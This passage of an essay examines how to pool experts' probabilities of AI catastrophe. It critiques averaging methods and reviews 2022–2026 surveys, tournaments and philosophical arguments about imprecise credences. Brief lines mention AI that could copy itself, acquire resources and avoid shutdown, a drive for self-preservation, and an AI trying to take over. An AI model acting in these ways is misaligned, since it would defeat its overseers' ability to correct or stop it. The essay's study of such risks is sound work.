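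An analyst who wants one number has to fill in the missing estimate. Dividing the political scientist's 10% equally between extinction and survival, which gives an average of 5% for extinction, applies the principle of indifference again, to a question that the political scientist never answered. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, examines four proposals for such cases and argues that none works. It is usually better to ask the political scientist the missing question than to use any formula.

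Different partitions can also make experts appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two experts have knowledge that supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, but each gives that figure only 90% weight and gives the other 10% to an equal split among the cases they consider. One considers two cases, catastrophe or not, and answers 6.8%. The other considers ten cases, one of which is catastrophe, and answers 2.8%. The experts have the same view of AI and both answers are too high, so their average, 4.8%, is also too high and only appears to be a compromise between two views.

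### Equal weights where forecasters get feedback

Economists have combined forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s, and they can check the results against what happened. A plain average often beats one that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors, even though in theory the weighted average should do better. James Stock and Mark Watson named this result the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

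Much of the explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights and do it badly. Suppose one forecaster's squared error averages 1 and another's averages 1.5, and their errors are independent. The ideal weights are 60% and 40%, which reduce the average squared error to 0.6. Equal weights reduce it to 0.625, which is almost as good. If an analyst's estimate of the ideal weights is typically off by ten percentage points, her weights do no better on average than equal weights. Even with well-behaved errors, she needs a record of roughly two dozen past forecasts to match equal weights.

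So the puzzle is evidence that small differences in skill are hard to exploit, but not that equal weights are safe when the differences are large. If the second forecaster's average squared error were 9, equal weights would give 2.5, much worse than ignoring that forecaster.

In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, analysts test experts before combining their estimates. They ask each expert questions from the same field to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. The expert gives a range for each quantity, often with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, describes the two scores computed from these answers. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match the true answers, and the information score rewards narrow ranges. Together they determine the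 expert's weight, which can be zero.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a measure combining accuracy and informativeness, though equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone. Hanea reports the standard objection that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. The 2017 results suggest that analysts can measure them well enough to be useful, at least when the test questions resemble the real ones.

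That condition is hard to meet for AI catastrophe. One can test experts on next year's benchmark scores, company revenues or new laws, and success is some evidence of good judgement. But a person could predict benchmark scores very well and have no idea whether people can control a system much more capable than themselves, a question on which nobody has a record.

The economists' results are just as hard to apply to AI catastrophe. Inflation forecasters typically disagree about whether it will be, say, 2% or 3%, and the arithmetic and geometric means of those figures are nearly identical. For 0.1% and 25%, the arithmetic mean is about eight times the geometric mean. A central bank also benefits from a rule that does well on average over many quarters, because good forecasts offset bad ones. An AI catastrophe is a single event that might leave no later forecasts to offset an error. Equal weights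 may still be the best an outsider can do, but only because she can't justify any others, and she shouldn't cite the economists' success as evidence that her average is accurate.

### Pushing the average outwards

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious when people have different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an arithmetic mean of forecasts is under-confident in this sense and uses the forecasters' information inefficiently. The usual remedy is extremising, which moves the pooled estimate away from 50%, often by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1.

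Extremising works well in forecasting tournaments, where organisers can fit the power to thousands of answered questions. Ville Satopää and colleagues found that powers between about 1.2 and 3.9 gave the best results. Even without extremising, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median on tournament questions and on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Philip Tetlock, whose team ran one of the largest tournaments, has written that extremising helps less when forecasters have already shared what they know. This fits the theory, because the average is too cautious only when each forecaster lacks information that others have.

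For the sceptic and the worried expert, a power of 1.5 reduces the pooled estimate from 1.8% to 0.25%. A power of 2 reduces it to 0.03%, the same result as multiplying their odds with a prior of 50%. Both calculations treat 50% as the starting point, which makes sense if they both started there. If they started at 1%, a pooled estimate of 1.8% means that their evidence on balance favours catastrophe, and one should extremise away from 1%. A power of 1.5 then raises the estimate to 2.4%, about ten times the 0.25% obtained by extremising away from 50%.

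In a tournament, researchers can use the answered questions to find which starting point and power work best for extremising, but there are no answered questions about human extinction. Most people who publish a P(doom) have also read the same arguments, so there may be little separate information for extremising to recover.

### Froolow's 1.6%

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow used pooling to argue that the AI safety community overestimates the risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* borrows its method from a 2018 article by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps similar to Carlsmith's. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence and set no deadline for the outcome, an existential catastrophe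 caused by an out-of-control AI.

The average answers to the six steps multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. He then wrote a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About 38% of the products were below 1%, about half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the odds for all 5,000 products corresponds to a probability of 1.6%.

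Froolow attributes the low figure to multiplying a chain of probabilities. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and a high answer at another step can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. He concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

The description of the products is correct, but it doesn't follow that anyone should use their geometric mean, 1.6%, as a probability. Imagine 5,000 bags, each with a share of red balls equal to one of the products. Someone picks a bag at random and draws a ball. The chance that it is red is the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 shares, which in Froolow's simulation is about 9.6%. A bookmaker who relied on the geometric mean would charge £1.60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the ball is red, and would lose about £8 per ticket on average. If the products are chances in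 different possible worlds, as Froolow describes them, a bettor should use 9.6%.

Spreading out the uncertainty does not by itself lower the average. When a simulation draws each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the steps' arithmetic means, apart from sampling error. Froolow's 18.7% was higher because he averaged the answers to each step using the geometric mean of odds. The fall to 9.6% therefore came from switching to arithmetic averages for the steps, and the further fall to 1.6% came from switching back to a geometric average for the products.

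The comparison with aliens fails for a related reason. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there are ten billion other civilisations or none. The average number would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone, so the average is a poor guide to whether we should expect to see anyone. With AI, the quantity that varies between possible worlds is already the probability of catastrophe. If the risk is 20% in half of the possible worlds and zero in the rest, the overall probability is 10%, the same as if the risk were 10% in every world.

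Froolow has replied that both averages can plausibly be defended, that he only weakly prefers the geometric one, and that his main point concerns the whole distribution. The geometric mean is defensible if the 5,000 products are noisy estimates of a single risk by 5,000 real forecasters, but the simulation assembled each product from the answers of up to six people. Combining answers this way assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others.

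That assumption can change the result a great deal. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 20% probability and another gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.8%, because few mixtures take all six answers from the same person. In Froolow's survey, keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to about 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

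Froolow advises spending more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and suggests concentrating on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. That is sensible if researchers can discover facts that separate the two kinds of world, but his survey can't show how likely each kind is. Half of the simulated products were below 3% because of how 42 people's opinions varied, and those opinions could vary just as much if the evidence supported a single figure of 1% or 30%.

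## How surveys and forecasting tournaments produced their figures

Froolow's 42 respondents were already interested in AI risk, and no pooling rule can correct for that. For the better-known estimates, researchers chose different groups in different ways and asked them about different events, so a figure means little without knowing who gave it and what question they were answering.

### The expert panel in 2026

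The newest estimates from human experts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose question about slow and rapid progress went wrong in 2025. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute also questions superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panel members gave one answer assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

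The first two columns below give the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The other two come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which gives the experts' medians with no assumption about progress and the median forecast of four AI models.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, no assumption | Four AI models |
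|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The institute describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would push governments to act before a larger one could happen.

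The threshold of 10% of humanity strongly affects the estimates. When the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI.

### Other estimates from 2026

The institute picked the four AI models in the table (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro) for their scores on a general index of AI capability. It updates their forecasts regularly, and the ones shown date from 10 September. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

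In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their answers are weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because the models learned from much the same text, including people's arguments and estimates about this question. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all 241 are worth about two independent forecasters by the formula for correlated experts.

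In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which panel members see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. That is over thirty times the other panel's 0.3% for 2030.

Most of the gap comes from the definition of "catastrophic", which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). A million deaths is far fewer than ten per cent of humanity, which is over 800 million people. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%, but they can't simply be combined because one disaster could count under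 several headings.

Even so, the definitions may not explain everything. The longitudinal panel's 62% was for an event with a lower threshold for deaths and the same threshold for damage. Its experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance of one by that date. That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi experts' 10% or more for each of 18 risks, unless they had in mind losses that build up gradually, as losses from fraud might, and the longitudinal panel was thinking of single events.

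Selection can have an equally large effect. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields who were about to attend a summit on existential security estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%. People who thought the risk was tiny would have had little reason to build a career in those fields or go to the summit.

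### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers with published risk estimates is still AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The group also ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2024, but according to its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, it had not yet published the 2024 results.

The researchers answered different versions of the question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. For a version limited to the next 100 years, the mean answer was 14.4%. A third version asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

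The third version should have received a lower probability than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Instead it received a higher one, so the wording produced logically inconsistent answers, as it did with the questions about tasks and occupations. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. Depending on the figure used, a journalist could truthfully write that either a majority or a minority of researchers see at least a 10% risk.

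Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know what AI researchers think. Van Erven's complaint is reasonable, but more detail might not have produced lower numbers, because the version of the question that named a cause had the highest median.

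Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, and a person could reasonably hold it with a P(doom) of 2% or 50%.

### Are there really two camps?

The "tool" and "agent" camps come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship Field was on.

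With a response rate of 10%, a modest difference in people's willingness to reply can distort the result. If 30% of the people emailed were worried about AI, and they were twice as likely to answer as the rest, they would make up 46% of the respondents.

Field asked how much people agreed with nine statements. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews.

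The evidence for two *separate* groups is weaker than that suggests. Answers would also be correlated if people were spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most of them somewhere in the middle. Field's diagram of the camps links any two statements with a correlation of at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. An outsider who gives half her credence to each camp is assuming a sharper division than the evidence shows.

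Field also found that the people least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. For example, 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But the correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, and it could arise because people who find the arguments plausible read more of them. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, because the texts took only a few minutes to read.

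### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk. The survey used the first version of the AI Impacts question, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range, whereas the AI researchers' median had been 5%.

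Kestin and Soares accept that self-selection probably explains much of this, since most people who spend an evening on a book with that title are already worried about the subject. The added assumption may have raised the answers too.

The list of answers probably influenced the audience too. The researchers had typed in any number, but the audience chose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip". More than half of the researchers' answers would have fallen in the bottom two ranges, while the other five ranges were for higher estimates.

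If people had picked one of the seven ranges at random, four sevenths of them (57%) would have put the risk at 40% or higher. The average would have been 50%, using the midpoint of each range as Kestin and Soares do. The actual figures before the talk were 57% and 50.5%. The audience surely wasn't answering at random, since 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But we can't tell from the summary figures whether people had a considered opinion or no opinion.

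After the talk, the mean rose to 56.9% and the median moved up one range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and a talk by a sceptic might well have led them to lower their estimates.

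### Four months of paid argument

People who already have a view are much harder to persuade. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The rules defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

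Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament instead tested bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. Those who were best at predicting others also gave lower estimates of every risk. This may reflect good judgement, but superforecasters were the largest group in the tournament, and it is easier to predict the answers of people who think like you.

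Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They think the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which people do more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they note that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

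The second of these findings looks like a bias, but the first can be explained equally well without one. The usual argument for AI catastrophe concerns systems far more capable than those of 2022, so anyone who accepted it would make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by the time it came. He also said he was working with a dozen people, most of them behind anonymous usernames.

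The figures also depend on which experts took part. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusual in other ways too. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that their general outlook on danger influenced their estimates, along with any particular argument about AI.

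Experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but these were different experts, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become calmer. The longitudinal panel follows the same people over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Expecting a larger impact doesn't necessarily mean expecting a larger risk.

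### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

After the tournament, critics suggested that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained themselves well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to give an AI catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

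The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
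| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The 0.1% and 25% that illustrated the pooling rules are therefore the starting medians. The final medians would lower the arithmetic mean from 12.6% to 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.8% to 1.7%.

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the worried participants' estimates. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one gave a reason that sounds like the result of a debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

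The definition of existential catastrophe was also very strict. Short of extinction, the world economy had to stay under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. A future in which AI holds all the power and billions of people live comfortably wouldn't count, though many people would call it doom. The strict definition doesn't explain the disagreement, because the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%, when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

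The two groups also agreed that powerful AI is probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But the sceptics still gave a 30% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%.

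This reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. There is no obvious way to average these starting points, and a participant who found the other side's unreasonable had little reason to change their estimate just because somebody explained it clearly.

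The project also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

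One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. This deserves some weight, but how much depends on whether people with those records are also accurate on questions like AI catastrophe.

### Has any group earned extra weight?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

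| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so a person who misjudged that would have been wrong four times for the same reason. Treating them as one result raises the experts' weight in an average from a half to between two thirds and four fifths, and only for forecasts of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 and leave the superforecasters almost no weight, but that would be valid only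 if the results were independent.

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on climate technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

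More recent evidence on AI progress supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated that progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

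Superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In spring 2026, their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median, so a weight based on the record from 2022 would already be out of date.

In 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November 2026. The experts had thought such a result more likely than not by 2040, so their forecast didn't plainly fail. But a 60% chance spread over 15 years at a constant rate is only about 6% a year, and most people would have given the first year or so less than that, because AI was at its weakest then.

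### From short-term accuracy to catastrophe

People who underestimated AI progress should probably raise their estimates of catastrophe, but the panel's answers suggest that the increase would be small compared with the existing disagreement. Suppose progress can only be slow or rapid, and someone accepts the experts' median estimates of catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 3.6%. If recent events persuade her to raise that chance to 60%, her estimate rises to 6.8%. That is a substantial change, but the estimates of the sceptics and worried participants of 2023 initially differed by a factor of about 250, even though both groups already agreed that powerful AI was coming.

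The institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' views on long-term risks. It found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views, and the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about AI than the others.

Waiting until 2030 will not settle the disagreement either. The tournament's median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by then at 0.0001%, and the median AI expert put it at 0.02%. If humanity survives until 2030, which both considered almost certain, the evidence will favour the superforecaster's estimate by a factor of only 1.0002.

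Forecasters' good general records don't fill this gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were mostly settled within two years, and nobody knows how much of their skill remains when they forecast 75 years ahead.

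The same doubt applies to AI models. They roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by a margin too small to be statistically significant. But as Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions. The models' figure of 12.3% for 2100 may be better than the experts' 5%, but the models' record so far doesn't show that it is.

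### Medians, means and divided opinion

Most of these studies report a median, which does not show how high the estimates above it are. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers gave 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%.

One extreme answer can shift a mean much more than a median. The 11 sceptics began with a median of 0.10% and a mean of 0.54%, and half of that mean came from one person who said 3%.

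When opinion falls into two clusters, the median can be close to almost nobody's estimate. At the start of the 2023 project, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 3% and the lowest among the worried participants was 4%. The median of all 22 people was the midpoint of these two estimates, 3.5%. By the end, the two figures had fallen to 2% and 2.4%, so the combined median fell to 2.2%, although the sceptics' own median had risen slightly.

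The mean of all 22 starting estimates was 14.5%, but it depended on the institute's decision to invite equal numbers from each side. With twice as many similar sceptics, it would have been 9.8%. The institute chose an equal split to set up a fair debate, and that split is not evidence of how many people hold each view or which view is right.

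## Giving a range, or no probability at all

Someone who thinks any compromise between the sceptics and the worried participants would be arbitrary can instead report a range of probabilities, or no probability at all, but she still has to decide what to do about AI.

### Keeping every probability the evidence allows

A person with an imprecise credence has a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the standard model, in which she keeps every probability function that her evidence leaves open. A probability function is a complete and consistent assignment of probabilities to all the claims she considers. If her evidence seems compatible with the sceptics' 0.1%, the worried participants' 25% and everything in between, then her credence in an existential catastrophe by 2100 is that whole range.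 She does not favour the midpoint. She thinks catastrophe is less likely than not, because every function in her set gives it a probability below 50%, but she has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six with a fair die.

A set of probability functions contains more information than the range of probabilities it gives each claim. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. The probability of drawing a blue marble ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing a yellow one, but in every function the two add up to 2/3. This helps with the person who was totally uncertain whether AI would kill everyone by 2050, and also whether it would by 2100. Giving both claims 50% ruled out extinction between those dates. With a set of functions, both claims can have the same wide range while many of the functions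 still give extinction between those dates some probability.

New evidence changes each function separately. A finding that is ten times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe moves 0.1% to about 1% and 25% to 77%, so the range gets much wider in percentage points. The odds at the top are still 333 times the odds at the bottom, and no amount of evidence will reduce that ratio if it multiplies the odds by the same factor in every function. A person who starts with the full range from 0% to 100% can't learn anything from such evidence, because the updated probabilities still fill the whole range. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Some would solve it by forbidding the full range as a starting point, and others by discarding functions that gave very low probabilities to what then happened.

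### Joyce's case against a sharp 50%

The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is thin, anyone who gives a precise credence is claiming knowledge that nobody has. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, discusses Joyce's example of a coin from a factory that can make coins with any bias. Someone who knows nothing else about the coin might apply the principle of indifference to the possible biases and be 50% confident of heads.

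But if she treats every bias as equally likely, then in 100 tosses every number of heads from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, or 16.8%, slightly more than the 16.7% chance of rolling a one with a fair die. So she should prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to the same bet on rolling a one. Joyce doubts that a person who knows nothing about the coin has any basis for this preference. He thinks she should keep every chance of heads that the evidence allows, which may be the full range from 0% to 100%.

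### White's painted coin

White, who defended the principle of indifference against the cube factory objection, also argues against ranges. In his example, Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim, p, is true. Mark has no idea, so his credence in p is the range from 0% to 100%. Jack paints over both faces of the coin, writes "p" on one and "not p" on the other, and tells Mark that the true statement is on the heads side. Jack then tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up.

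1. Before the toss, Mark is 50% confident of heads, because he knows the coin is fair.
2. Once he sees "p", he knows that the coin landed heads if p is true and tails if it isn't. His credence in heads must now equal his credence in p.
3. Seeing "p" tells him nothing about whether p is true, so his credence in p should stay at 0% to 100%.
4. His credence in heads must therefore spread from 50% to the whole range from 0% to 100%.

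This spreading is called dilation. It looks wrong, because Mark has only seen which of two uninformative labels came up. He would have ended up with the same range if "not p" had come up, so he knows before the toss what his credence in heads will be. Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, a person who knows what she will rationally believe later should believe it now. Mark would then have to give up his 50% credence in heads before the toss, merely because someone painted a coin he knows to be fair. White concludes that Mark should have been 50% confident of p all along.

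Dilation seems less strange if we consider each function separately. If a function gives p a 90% probability, seeing "p" face up is good evidence of heads. If it gives p 10%, seeing "p" is good evidence of tails. The label is irrelevant only if the probability is exactly 50%. Since Mark has no view on p, he has no view on whether the label is evidence of heads or tails.

Joyce accepts dilation but denies that it breaks the reflection principle. Topey explains in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce thinks the two later belief states only look alike. The functions that give heads a high probability after "p" are the ones that give it a low probability after "not p", so Mark is not bound to end up in any single state. Topey objects that belief states with precise credences also differ in their details, yet the principle still applies to them. For example, if someone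 knows that she will be 40% confident of rain tomorrow whether or not her team wins tonight, she should be 40% confident now, even though what she will know about the match depends on the result.

That is a good objection if Mark's attitude to heads consists only of the range. Joyce can answer that the difference in Mark's case, unlike the result of a match, concerns heads itself. Each function also obeys the principle. For example, the function that gives p 90% gives heads 90% after one label and 10% after the other, which average 50%.

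The philosopher Dylan Dodd replied that White's argument is really an argument for the principle of indifference, and that a parallel argument leads to an obviously false conclusion. If a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, for example, giving each country a probability of 50% makes the total 150%. White could say that anyone who knows there are three possibilities has some idea about each, but then his argument would apply to fewer claims than it seemed to.

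Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider whether changing how people update, or restricting which belief states are reasonable, could prevent dilation. Forbidding the full range of 0% to 100% would prevent belief inertia but not dilation, because a credence in p of 10% to 90% would still widen Mark's credence in heads to the same range.

The puzzle is milder for AI catastrophe if the range lies entirely below 50%. Suppose p is "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100" and Mark's range for it is 0.1% to 25%. If "p" comes up, his credence in heads becomes 0.1% to 25%, and if "not p" comes up, it becomes 75% to 99.9%. He can't tell in advance which range he will have. The change also makes sense, because he already thought that p was probably false and so that "p" was probably on the tails side.

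### Carr's defence of precise credences

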